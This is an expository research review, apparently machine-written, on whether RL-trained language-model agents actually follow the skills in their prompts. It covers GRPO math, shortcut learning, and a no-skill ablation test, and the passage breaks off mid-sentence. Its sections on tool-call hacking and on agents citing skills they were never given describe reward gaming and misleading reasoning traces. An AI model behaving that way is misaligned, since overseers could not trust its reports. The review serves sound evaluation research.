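# Whether agents trained by reinforcement learning use the skills they are given: shortcuts on easy tasks and how to test for them

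## Skills, outcome rewards and shortcuts

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until the task ends. Developers often give such an agent a *skill*, a written procedure for a kind of task, either by putting it in the agent's prompt or by letting the agent fetch it. Researchers also train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward usually depends only on whether the agent completed the task, so an agent can learn to succeed without using its skill, and researchers can't tell from its success rate whether it used the skill.

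*Skill0.5* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two trained agents that were given the same task in a simulated kitchen, to put a hot potato in the fridge. Their prompts contained a skill named "Direct Post-Heat Placement", with the text: "After heating, navigate straight to the destination and place the object once." One agent finished in seven steps, while the other heated the potato, carried it to the fridge, cooled it there and ran out of steps. The agent that failed seems to have ignored the skill. It is harder to tell whether the successful agent used it, because the task itself names the fridge and an agent could get the potato there without reading the skill.

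### What a skill is and how it reaches the agent

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable package of files for a class of agent tasks. Every package must contain a SKILL.md file, with a name and a one-line description at the top and instructions in ordinary language below. Scripts, templates and reference documents are optional, and 59.9% of the roughly 767,000 packages that Li and colleagues downloaded contained only one file. The median instruction file is about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

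The skills in reinforcement-learning experiments are smaller. *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a name, a principle and a condition for when it applies. A stronger language model writes the skills from records of earlier attempts, including failures. *General skills* apply to every task in an environment, such as searching places the agent has not visited, checking that an action is possible before trying it, and stopping only after verifying the goal. *Task-specific skills* apply to one kind of task, as the potato rule does to heating. Zhu and colleagues use the same collection, with 12 general skills for their household environment, 15 for their shopping environment and around five task-specific skills for each kind of task.

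A skill can reach the prompt by three routes:

- **Always present.** Xia and colleagues keep the general skills in the prompt throughout.
- **Retrieved by similarity.** An embedding model turns the task description and each task-specific skill into a list of numbers, and the software inserts the skills whose numbers lie closest to the task's. Xia and colleagues insert up to six, Zhu and colleagues three.
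- **Fetched by the agent.** Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work this way. The program around the model, called the *harness*, runs the tools and controls what enters the prompt. As Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, describe it, the harness first shows the model only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. The model judges whether one applies, and only then does the harness load the full text. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, use a variant in which the agent types a search query and receives the three best-matching skills in full.

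A tester's checks depend on how the skill text reaches the agent. If software inserts the text, the agent has it, and the tester has to check what the agent does with it. If the agent must fetch the text, the tester also has to check whether the agent opened it, since that may be why a skill went unused.

### ALFWorld and WebShop

Most of the direct evidence about trained agents comes from two simulated environments and small open models. Xia et al. and Zhu et al. both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024.

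ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of a household. The agent reads a description of what is in view, types a command such as "go to fridge 1", and reads the result. ALFWorld has six kinds of task. In four of them, the agent puts an object somewhere, either as it is or after cleaning, heating or chilling it. In the fifth, it puts away two objects, and in the sixth, it examines an object under a lamp. Zhu and colleagues trained their agents on plain placing, cleaning and chilling, and held back the other three kinds of task and their skills for testing. Such tasks and skills are *unseen*, though papers usually call them "out-of-distribution" or "OOD". The potato task and its skill were therefore new to both agents.

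In WebShop, the agent receives a shopper's request, searches an online shop and buys a product that should match. Zhu and colleagues sorted the environment's 12,087 requests into seven product categories and held back accessories, beauty and health, and home decor. WebShop has two measures that are easy to confuse. One is a graded score that gives partial credit for meeting some of the shopper's conditions, and the other is the share of requests satisfied in full. Xia and colleagues' agent averaged 85.2 on the graded score and fully satisfied 72.7% of requests.

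### Outcome reward and the GRPO advantage

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. An *outcome reward* is a training reward that depends only on whether the agent completed the task. For example, if the task is to put a hot potato in the fridge, the reward is 1 if the hot potato is there at the end and 0 otherwise. The *pass rate* is the share of rollouts on a task that succeed.

Both teams train with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each rollout against other rollouts of the same task. The agent attempts the task several times, eight in both teams' experiments. Each rollout then receives an *advantage*, the number that determines how strongly training makes that rollout more or less likely:

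advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about +0.58, and each failure gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about −1.73. Training raises the probability of the actions in the six successful rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the two failures. The method also clips the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

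For a pass rate *p* between 0 and 1, the formula gives every success √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and every failure −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). As the pass rate rises, each success gets less weight and each failure, now rarer, gets more. When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal.

This calculation doesn't use the skill. The skill is in the prompt and may well influence what the agent does, but a successful attempt receives +0.58 whether or not the agent followed the potato rule.

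### What counts as a shortcut

Zhu and colleagues warn that as success rates rise on easy tasks, an agent may memorise which actions go with a task's wording and stop using the skill. They call this shortcut learning. A *shortcut* here is a way of succeeding on the training tasks that does not depend on the skill and fails when the tasks or the skill change. For example, if every training task that mentions a mug ends at the coffee machine, an agent can succeed on those tasks by always carrying mugs there, but it will fail when a new task or a revised skill requires putting the mug on a shelf.

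"Shortcut" here doesn't refer to the number of steps, so a shortcut can be long and roundabout. The agent that finished the potato task in seven steps took a short route, but its actions matched the skill.

A shortcut also differs from cheating the grader. An agent that cheats collects the reward without doing the task, for instance by altering a file that the grader checks. In the mug example, the reward is correct because the mug is at the coffee machine. A better grader of final results would give the same reward.

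*Internalisation* means that the agent has learned the content of the skill and can carry it out without the text. It is harder to tell apart from a shortcut because agents with either one can succeed on the training tasks without the text. New tasks that the same skill covers can distinguish them, since the learned procedure still applies there and the memorised link does not. Some researchers want agents to internalise skills. SKILL0, one of the methods that Zhu and colleagues compare with their own, withdraws the skills during training until the agent works with none. Their own method, Skill0.5, aims to internalise the general skills and leaves the task-specific ones in the prompt. Even an agent that has internalised a skill well may not follow a revised version of it.

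### Five things an evaluation can measure

Studies that seem to disagree about whether an agent uses its skills have often measured different things. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review that draws on a hundred papers, Zhang (2026) separates five levels of measurement. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the potato task.

| Level | What it measures | In the potato task |
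|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Which skills the agent can see or call | The heating skill is among those on offer |
| Retrieval | Which skills the search ranks highly for this task | The heating skill ranks near the top |
| Activation | Whether a skill's full text enters the prompt | The agent has the placement rule in front of it |
| Use | Whether the agent follows the text, and how | After heating, it goes to the fridge and places the potato once |
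| Outcome | Success, along with cost, time and risk | The hot potato is in the fridge |

Zhang cautions against reading the levels as a strict chain. The sequence can recur at every step of a long task, and a skill can affect the result without passing through all five levels. For example, skill names and descriptions in the prompt may change what an agent does even if it never opens the skills themselves. In the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments, software handles the first three levels and an outcome reward scores only the fifth, so neither checks the fourth level, use.

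An agent can load a skill without fully following it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, tested eight models on 177 tasks built around 79 real skills. They scored compliance as the weighted share of a skill's requirements that the agent met, excluding requirements that a strong model would meet from the task prompt alone. GPT-5.5, running in Claude Code, opened the right skill in 97% of runs, but its compliance in those runs averaged 0.625.

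An agent can also follow a skill and gain nothing. Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills, then gave these to fresh sessions. One task was to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The agent wrote in its skill that the scan was in millimetres and included a thousandfold conversion. In both runs that Li and colleagues examined, the new session used the supplied script without question and reported a mass wrong by three orders of magnitude, though every other step was correct. Ten days later the grader was changed to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the case is better evidence that agents follow the skills they are given than that this skill did harm.

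Skills chosen by people did much better in the same benchmark, raising the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but the pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues attribute these drops to skills that prescribe needlessly heavy methods, replace a better approach or point the agent to a tool it cannot debug. Each drop was small, though. The largest, 7.4 percentage points, amounts to four of the 54 runs per task in each condition (three trials for each of 18 combinations of model and harness).

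Success is also a poor measure of how much of a skill an agent has exercised. In *Skill Coverage* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had nearly equal success rates on the SkillsBench tasks (53.26% and 52.87%), but exercised 43.60% and 38.66% of the behaviours documented in the skills. Low coverage does not necessarily mean that an agent neglected a skill, since a skill written for a class of tasks will contain steps that a given task does not need.

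### Why it matters after training

Skills are appealing because people can change them without retraining the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, note that developers version skill files, share them and adapt them for different projects. Their 20 August 2026 snapshot of two public collections contained 124,425 entries. A deployed agent is therefore likely to encounter skills created after its training ended, and older skills whose contents have changed since then.

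An agent that does not read its skills will not adapt when they change. If the kitchen's owner rewrites the potato rule so that hot food must cool on the counter first, an agent that learned to succeed without reading the rule will keep putting hot potatoes in the fridge. Its training record would not have revealed the problem, because following the rule and acting out of habit earned the same reward as long as the two agreed. The same problem arises with a new skill for a new kind of task, so Zhu and colleagues test on unseen tasks paired with unseen skills.

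Even when an agent reads a skill, its results may not improve. Cheng and colleagues ran the same skills under nine combinations of model and harness, and on 32 of 87 tasks (36.78%) the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. A deployer needs to know whether the agent responds to a changed skill and whether that response helps. Results from a different combination may not show either.

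## How outcome rewards can leave a skill unused, and what trained agents do

Training on an outcome reward teaches an agent to follow a skill only if attempts that follow it succeed more often than attempts that don't. On an easy task, the two success rates can be nearly equal.

### Two routes to the same reward

Suppose an agent has two ways of doing a task. With probability *q* it follows the skill, and then it succeeds with probability *a*. Otherwise it takes a shortcut, such as carrying every mug to the coffee machine, and succeeds with probability *b*. Its pass rate is

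pass rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Training adjusts the model's weights, not *q* itself. Let a single number *z* stand for the weights that govern the choice, and let *q* = sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The slope of the sigmoid is *q*(1 − *q*), so the slope of the pass rate in *z* is

gradient = *q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)

On average, reinforcement learning changes *z* in proportion to this gradient, so *q* rises if the skill works better than the shortcut and falls if it works worse. If the two work equally well, the agent earns the same reward however often it follows the skill, so the gradient is zero at every value of *q*.

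Suppose the agent follows the skill in half of its attempts and succeeds in 90% of those, while its shortcut succeeds 50% of the time. The pass rate is 70% and the gradient is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. If practice then improves the shortcut to 88% and changes nothing else, the pass rate rises to 89%, which looks like progress on a training chart. But the gradient falls to 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, a twentieth of what it was.

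The gradient towards the skill is at most *q* times the failure rate, so a high pass rate always keeps it small. This limit holds because *a* − *b* can't exceed 1 − *b*, and failed shortcut attempts, which are a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) of all attempts, can't exceed the overall failure rate. At a pass rate of 95%, the gradient is at most 0.05, and it is lower still if the agent seldom follows the skill.

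A zero gradient leaves *q* unchanged on average, so an agent needs some other cause to move towards the shortcut. One possible cause is that the skill is less reliable than the shortcut, for instance because the similarity search keeps inserting a rule that doesn't fit the task. Then *a* is smaller than *b*, and training lowers *q*.

The agent may also rarely use skills at the start of training. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 when the agent follows the skill in half its attempts but only about 0.02 when it does so in 2% of them. With so few attempts using the skill, the agent is slow to learn that it works better, even on a hard task. Xia and colleagues had a base model that had not learned to use skills effectively, so before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned it on worked examples in which a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, applied them. Without this stage, final success on ALFWorld was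 65.2% instead of 89.9%. The examples also taught the agent how to do household tasks, so better use of skills may not account for the whole difference. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model helped preserve the habit of using skills. This kind of penalty still acts when the rewards give no signal.

The calculation treats one task in isolation, but an agent uses the same weights for many tasks. Hard tasks where the skill makes a difference can therefore keep the agent reading skills, even though easy tasks don't reward it for doing so. This effect weakens as training goes on. When Zhu and colleagues tracked the difficulty of their ALFWorld training tasks, most were hard at first, but easy tasks gradually became the majority.

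### GRPO on tasks the agent already solves

GRPO estimates the gradient from a small group of attempts, and it gets no signal from a group of eight when all eight succeed. At a pass rate of 95%, this happens in about 66% of groups (0.95 to the eighth power), and at 99% it happens in about 92%.

If seven of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each success then gets an advantage of about +0.38, whichever route it took, and the failure gets about −2.65. Suppose four attempts followed the skill, four took the shortcut, and the failure was a shortcut attempt. The advantages add up to about +1.5 for the skill attempts and −1.5 for the shortcut attempts, so the update makes the agent more likely to follow the skill. If a skill attempt had failed instead, the update would make the agent more likely to take the shortcut. When both routes are equally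 reliable, these updates cancel out over many groups, but in any one training run *q* can drift, possibly towards the shortcut.

Research on *saturated* tasks, which the model already solves nearly every time, supports the first half of this account. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The larger model, with four billion parameters, already solved 82.5% of the test problems before this training. GRPO raised this to 86.4%, and raised its score on the much harder AIME25 competition problems from 21.5% to 26.6%. Liang and colleagues then had the model produce half of the attempts in each group by choosing each token at random from the few most likely ones, so its solutions varied more and some failed. With this change, the same model reached 90.8% on MATH and 41.7% on AIME25.

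Plain GRPO had evidently left a lot unlearned. Liang and colleagues go further, describing it as collapsing onto a few safe solutions, and the randomness of the model's choices did stay flat throughout training. But GRPO improved both models on all five benchmarks in the main comparison, so saturation slowed learning in this experiment without reversing it.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses the same shortage of failures by starting some of the model's attempts from the opening of a failed solution. The model is more likely to fail from there, so problems that had stopped providing a training signal provide one again.

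Both experiments concern mathematics, and neither gave the model a skill. Their remedies also might not help an agent that ignores its skills. Extra failures restore a training signal about success, but this signal reinforces the skill over the shortcut only if attempts that use the shortcut fail more often.

*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that agents fine-tuned on demonstrations with the skill text removed refer to skills that are not in their prompts. In ALFWorld, for example, one agent cited absent "skills" as its reason for searching a desk. Sixty GRPO updates with a task reward and no skills improved success from every starting point, but the rate of these false references remained at 69–86% of its earlier level and ended between 8.4% and 35.2%. For agents fine-tuned on corrected demonstrations, it ended at 0.4–5.2%. A false reference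 doesn't change whether the task succeeds, so an outcome reward does little to remove it. Reading an agent's reasoning for signs of skill use can therefore mislead, since the agent may cite a skill it has never been shown.

### Falling success on new tasks

The main evidence that trained agents take shortcuts comes from Zhu and colleagues. They trained several agents on ALFWorld for 120 steps of 16 tasks each and tracked their success on three sets of tasks: the training tasks, other tasks of the same kinds, and tasks of unseen kinds with unseen skills. The success of an agent using SkillRL, Xia and colleagues' method, kept rising sharply on the training tasks but declined on both other sets late in training. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a collapse into shortcut learning. An agent trained with their own method, Skill0.5, improved steadily on all three sets.

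A shortcut would produce the SkillRL curves, but so would ordinary overfitting. An agent that memorises where objects tend to be in its training rooms will do worse in other rooms, even if it still reads its skills carefully. To separate the two, a tester could run saved copies of the agent from different stages of training, with and without the skills. Zhu and colleagues make this kind of comparison on easy tasks while training their own agent, but they do not report measured skill gains for any agent.

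Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, got a different result with the same method. They trained a SkillRL agent on ALFWorld from a different model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it during training both with and without skills. Both success rates improved, which suggests that the late decline on familiar kinds of task is not an inevitable result of the method. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they did not hold out whole kinds of task, so their result does not show what happens on unseen tasks.

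Skill0.5's final score on unseen ALFWorld tasks was 58.5%, against 45.3% for SkillRL. Zhu and colleagues report only percentages, but these imply 53 tasks, of which Skill0.5 completed 31 and SkillRL 24. The percentages for each kind of task, and for an agent trained with plain GRPO and no skills, also convert to whole numbers of tasks.

| Kind of unseen task | Tasks | GRPO, no skills | SkillRL | Skill0.5 |
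|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine an object under a lamp | 13 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Heat an object and place it | 16 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Put away two objects | 24 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| All | 53 | 23 | 24 | 31 |

Skill0.5 solved seven more tasks than SkillRL, five of them two-object tasks. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 13.2-point difference runs from about −6 to +32 points, so the difference could be due to chance. On WebShop's 207 unseen requests, the difference was smaller, with Skill0.5 at 40.6% and SkillRL at 36.7%.

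The comparison between SkillRL and plain GRPO is better evidence on whether skills go unused. On familiar kinds of task, the SkillRL agent scored 90.8% against the GRPO agent's 80.5%. On unseen kinds, it completed only one more task than the GRPO agent, which had no skills, even though its prompt included new skills written for exactly those tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if the SkillRL agent had stopped reading task-specific skills or had never learned to apply new ones. But the two agents were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how the SkillRL agent would have done without its skills. It might have become worse at new tasks for some other reason and needed the skills just to match the GRPO agent.

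The WebShop results support the shortcut explanation less strongly. The SkillRL agent did almost as well on unseen product categories (36.7%) as on familiar ones (38.3%), and it beat plain GRPO on both.

### The cooled potato and the lamp

Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual failures. In one, the SkillRL agent cooled a potato in the fridge because it reasoned that it had to do so before placing it, though neither the task nor the skill required cooling. The agent had trained on tasks that involved chilling objects in the fridge, so this looks very much like a memorised link between a place and an action.

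Zhu and colleagues nevertheless blame the failure mainly on the prompt. It contained about 1,617 tokens of guidance, of which only about 190 (12%) were skills for the new kind of task. One of the general skills advised using "state-changing tools" early, which in their view triggered the old habit. The Skill0.5 agent, which succeeded, had about 214 tokens of guidance, all specific to the task. Both agents therefore had a similar amount of relevant text, but the agent that failed also had about 1,400 tokens of other guidance.

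The two explanations are compatible, since a long prompt may give an old habit its chance. They do call for different remedies. If the prompt is at fault, shortening it should fix the problem without any retraining, and running the SkillRL agent on the short prompt would have tested this. Zhu and colleagues report no such run. The same difficulty affects their main results, because each agent had a different prompt at test time:

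- **SkillRL** had all the general skills plus the task-specific ones.
- **Skill0.5** had only the task-specific ones.
- **SKILL0** had no skills on familiar kinds of task and only the new task-specific ones on unseen kinds.

The scores therefore compare combinations of training and prompt, and don't isolate the effect of either.

In the second failure, an agent trained with SKILL0 had to examine a bowl with a desk lamp. Its prompt contained a new skill, "Switch Lamp On", with an instruction to use the lamp as soon as the agent reached it. The agent picked up the bowl with the lamp in view, but then walked away to a side table and put the bowl down, as it would have in a placing task. It then repeatedly tried to pick up the lamp, and failed the task after 20 steps. At one point it cited a "Single Toggle Rule" in its reasoning and broke that rule with its next action. The Skill0.5 agent took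 the bowl, used the lamp and finished in four steps.

This is a clear case of an agent not following the text in front of it. But the agent had spent the last stage of its SKILL0 training learning to act without skills in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about agents that keep their skills in the prompt while training on an outcome reward. In another case, an agent trained with Shen and colleagues' method, SLIM, had a general breakdown rather than skipping the skill. It started looking for a CD when the task was about a pillow, and repeated the same pattern in five unrelated tasks.

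Zhu and colleagues chose each case to contrast a rival agent's failure with their own agent's success. The cases show that such failures happen, but not how often.

### Agents that could not do without the text

Some trained agents depend heavily on their skills, as researchers have found by removing them. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that can read images, on all six kinds of ALFWorld task. To save tokens, they gave it the skills and the history of the attempt as a compressed picture. They rewarded success, with a bonus on successful attempts for using a smaller picture. Neither part of the reward depended on whether the agent followed a skill.

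For comparison with their main method, they also trained two agents that had all the skills in the prompt from start to finish, which is close to what SkillRL does. Without the skills, the success of these two agents fell by 12.3 and 13.3 points. Lu and colleagues break down the second result by kind of task:

| Kind of task | With skills (%) | Without skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Place an object | 90.4 | 90.3 |
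| Clean and place | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Put away two objects | 81.3 | 85.7 |
| Examine under a lamp | 69.4 | 55.9 |
| Chill and place | 74.1 | 36.7 |
| Heat and place | 95.2 | 25.8 |
| Average | 85.9 | 72.6 |

The heating tasks were easy, with a pass rate of 95.2%, but the agent failed nearly three quarters of them without the text. A high pass rate alone therefore doesn't show that the agent has found a shortcut. In terms of the two routes, *a* was high on these tasks and *b* stayed low, so using the skill kept leading to higher outcome rewards on average.

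Removing an agent's skills also gives it an unfamiliar prompt, which could by itself lower its success, but this is unlikely to be the main cause here because the same change did no harm on placing, cleaning or two-object tasks. The agent that lost its skills also did worse than one that Lu and colleagues trained without any, which averaged 78.9%. This too suggests that the first agent had come to depend on its skills.

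On the three kinds of task where performance didn't drop, the agent may have been using a shortcut or may have internalised the skill. *SkillScaffold* (2026) gives an example of internalisation in ALFWorld. An agent kept putting down a bar of soap without cleaning it first, succeeded once a skill supplied the missing step, and later in training cleaned the soap without the skill.

Lu and colleagues also measured the skill gain at intervals while training their main agent. It was small at first because the untrained model made little use of the skills. It then rose, before falling back towards zero as the researchers withdrew the skills. The rise means that a reward with no term for skill use can teach an agent to use its skills, as long as using them increases the reward.

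Shen and colleagues found a similar dependence with a different model and method. Their method, SLIM, regularly removes skills one at a time during training, keeps those whose absence lowers success and discards those that no longer help. The reward was task success with a penalty for invalid actions. The finished agent scored 87.5% on ALFWorld with its remaining skills and 72.7% without them. Much of the drop came from cleaning tasks, where success fell from 91.4% to 46.9%. On plain placing tasks, it fell only from 92.9% to 91.4%. Because SLIM selects skills for their contribution, some gap is to be expected, and the result doesn't show how often agents depend on skills that weren't selected this way.

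On a set of search-based question-answering tasks, the same method produced an agent that scored 41.0% both with and without skills. Whether an agent trained on outcome rewards needs its skills therefore seems to depend on the tasks, and within ALFWorld even on the kind of household chore.

These findings conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues less than they may seem to, because Lu and colleagues removed familiar skills on familiar kinds of task, while Zhu and colleagues supplied new skills for new kinds. An agent could pass the first test but fail the second if it used the words of the heating skill as a cue for a well-practised routine and couldn't carry out a rule it had never seen. Lu and colleagues regard the dependence on skills as a defect, which they call over-reliance, because they want an agent that needs no skills.

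### Brittle shortcuts without a written skill

*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader claim that agents trained by reinforcement learning "often learn brittle, task-specific shortcuts". In this paper, a skill is a type of action, such as exploring or taking an object, and a reusable skill is a short sequence of these that recurs across successful attempts. The agents had no written skills, so the paper is not evidence about whether agents ignore skills they are given.

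ReuseRL starts from an outcome reward and subtracts a penalty when a successful attempt doesn't break down into a few recurring sequences. The tests used models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, taking the majority result of seven attempts at each task, plain GRPO succeeded on 84.3% of tasks in the familiar set and 79.9% in the unfamiliar set, while ReuseRL reached 97.1% and 93.3%.

Xu and colleagues also found that in the GRPO agent's successful attempts, 23.5% of actions had no effect and 40.4% were repeats, and an attempt took 15.3 steps on average. With ReuseRL, 1.8% of actions had no effect and 14.4% were repeats, and the average fell to 9.3 steps. The GRPO agent was clearly wasteful but less clearly brittle, since it scored 4.4 points lower on the unfamiliar set than on the familiar one, and the ReuseRL agent scored 3.9 points lower. ReuseRL improved the agent's scores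 on both sets by about the same amount.

A side result from a cooking game bears more directly on written procedures. Xu and colleagues trained one agent with a simple penalty on the number of steps. It won 64.0% of games, against 75.0% for an agent trained with plain GRPO, and 74% of its failures involved burned food. The game's cookbook tells the player to cook certain ingredients, but some of them arrive already cooked, and the agent cooked those again. The shortcut was to follow the recipe literally without checking whether the food was already cooked, so a tester who only checked whether the agent obeyed the recipe would have missed the problem.

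### Tools and robot instructions

Trained agents can ignore tool results as well as skills. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes research agents that call search tools but reason as if they had received no results. Developers usually reward such agents both for a correct final answer and for using the required format, which includes well-formed tool calls. An agent can earn both rewards while ignoring what the tools return. The paper calls this tool-call hacking. Its criterion is that when the meaning of the returned results changes, neither the agent's reasoning nor its answer changes accordingly. The paper also shows that one existing agent, DeepResearcher, used an increasingly narrow range of tools as training progressed. That narrowing is a sign of poor tool choice, but it doesn't by itself establish that the agent disregarded the results.

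The format reward complicates the comparison with skills because it rewards the call itself. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a closer parallel. Its model can zoom in on parts of an image before answering a question about it. When the researchers rewarded only accuracy, the model often skipped the tools and guessed from the original image, or zoomed in once without changing its answer much. When they added a reward for using tools, the model made more calls, but often after it had already written its answer.

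An outcome reward can also lead models to overuse tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models trained only on the correctness of their answers to mathematics problems called tools increasingly often, until they consistently exceeded an estimate of the most calls they could reasonably need. The smaller models overused tools the most. Such a reward doesn't penalize needless calls or ignored results, so both can persist through training.

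Studies show that robot policies trained by imitating demonstrations, without any outcome reward, can learn to ignore their instructions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports 21,350 trials of one such policy, OpenVLA-OFT, in LIBERO, a simulated test of robot manipulation. When the researchers replaced the instruction with unreadable text, the robot still succeeded 100% of the time in a group of tasks where the scene's layout already showed what to do. It succeeded 10% of the time in a group where the same scene could call for different actions. In the first group, the instruction had been redundant during training, and the policy had learned to do without it.

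In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot made nearly the same movements when told to put salad dressing in a basket as when given a string of random letters. It also reached for the dressing's usual spot after the researchers had removed the bottle.

Redundancy doesn't affect every policy equally. With unreadable instructions, π0.5 succeeded only 62–72% of the time on the tasks where OpenVLA-OFT scored 97–100%, so π0.5 was still making some use of the text. A policy that responds to an instruction may still not carry it out. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports robots that kept going for the old object after the instruction changed, even though their planned movements shifted and their internal activity revealed which object the new instruction named.

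## Comparing success with and without the skill

Researchers found that some robots were ignoring their instructions by scrambling the text and watching the robots succeed anyway. The *no-skill test* applies a similar idea to skills. A tester runs the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with the skill in its prompt and once without it, and compares the pass rates:

1. Choose the tasks, and fix the agent's weights, its sampling settings and its limits on steps and tokens.
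2. Run *G* rollouts of each task with the skill, and record the pass rate *p*.
3. Sort the tasks by *p* to separate the easy ones from the rest.
4. Run *G* more rollouts of each easy task without the skill, and record the pass rate *p_none*.
5. Subtract the second rate from the first, and average the result over the tasks.

The difference is the *skill gain*, which papers also call utilization gain, helpfulness or contrastive gap:

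skill gain = *p* − *p_none*

Zhu and colleagues make this comparison at every step of training Skill0.5. Each step uses a batch of 16 tasks, and the agent attempts each task eight times with the skill (*G* = 8). A task is hard if all eight attempts fail, easy if its pass rate is above a moving threshold, and medium otherwise. The threshold is the average of the mean pass rates of the last five batches, including the current one. If those means are 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75, the threshold is 0.68, so a task with six successes (0.75) is easy and a task with five (0.625) is medium. The agent then attempts each easy task eight more times without the skill. If it succeeds seven times with the skill and five times without it, the gain is 0.875 − 0.625 = 0.25. Zhu and colleagues use the attempts without the skill only to measure this gain, not to train the agent.

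Whether a task counts as easy under this rule depends on the agent's recent average pass rate. Early in training, when that average may be 0.2, a task that the agent solves twice in eight attempts counts as easy. If the agent solved every task in five successive batches, the threshold would be 1 and no task could exceed it. A moving threshold suits training because the agent keeps changing. In a stand-alone test, agents are easier to compare if the tester states a fixed threshold in advance, such as seven successes out of eight.

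### What to remove and what to keep the same

Skill0.5 has only task-specific skills in its prompt, so removing them leaves no skill text. A SkillRL agent also has general skills, and the tester has to decide whether to remove those too. The agent might rely on the general advice to verify the goal before stopping but ignore the rule about heating. If the tester removed both, the agent would succeed more often with skills than without, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it uses the heating rule. To find out whether an agent uses task-specific rules, the tester should keep the general skills in both sets of runs, or *arms*.

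Skills can also come with other guidance. In *TalentRL* (2026), the agent first picks a "talent", which supplies guidance of its own and influences which five skills the search returns. The training method runs three controls next to the full version:

- One keeps the talent and its guidance but withholds the skills.
- One keeps the guidance and only the top two skills.
- One drops the guidance and the talent's influence on the search, and supplies five skills chosen by similarity alone.

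Only the first of these measures what the skills add to the rest of the prompt. The same choice arises for agents that fetch their own skills, because their prompts list skill names and descriptions. If the tester removes this list too, the measured gain includes any effect of the list. Removing text also shortens the prompt, which a tester can control for by replacing the removed text with irrelevant text of the same length.

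A comparison of success with and without a skill needs to use the same model weights in both conditions. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniSkill* that an agent in training may have changed by the time it uses a new skill, and the updated agent might have succeeded without it. Comparing success before and after the skill is added therefore mixes the benefit of the skill with the agent's own progress.

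Comparing an agent trained with skills to one trained without them is also a different experiment. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Skip?*, trained one agent of each kind on ALFWorld and tested both every five training steps. The agent with skills was 21.8 points ahead at step 25 (66.3% against 44.5%) and 20.4 points behind at step 40 (59.3% against 79.7%). Neither difference is a skill gain, because the two agents had different weights. The reversal also shows how much a result can depend on when training stops. To find out whether skill use fades, testers should compare several checkpoints (saved copies of the agent) chosen in advance.

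The two arms should also start from the same situations. In ALFWorld this means using the same game file, so that the rooms and objects match. Sharing the random seed for the model's word choices matters less, because the prompts differ. The same random numbers can then lead to different words, and small differences soon grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) studied coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and found that even repeated runs with identical prompts often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and went on to different solutions.

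A shared seed doesn't bias the average gain, but independent seeds make its standard error easier to calculate. The sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses tokens, has to be the same with and without the skill. One of the coding agents solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Repeated runs differed even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token.

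Step limits can turn a difference in speed into a difference in success. Zhu and colleagues stop an ALFWorld attempt after 30 steps and a WebShop attempt after 15. If a skill only saves steps, the agent may succeed with it and run out of steps without it. This is a real benefit, but the tester should also record the number of steps to see that it comes from speed.

A skill also uses tokens, so Zhang asks separately whether adding it raises success, overhead included, and whether it is the best use of a fixed token budget. For the second question, the arm without the skill should get the saved tokens for other uses. Zhang cites a study by Hajimiri and colleagues that raised a plain web agent's limit from 10 steps to 15, roughly matching the token use of agents with added guidance. The advantage of the guidance then often disappeared. This result helps answer the second question, but it doesn't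 show whether agents use their skills, because an agent can use its skill fully and still do no better than an agent with more steps. A test of skill use should therefore give both arms the same step limit and leave enough room in the prompt for the skill.

### Noise in the gain on one task

If the rollouts are independent, the standard error of one task's gain is

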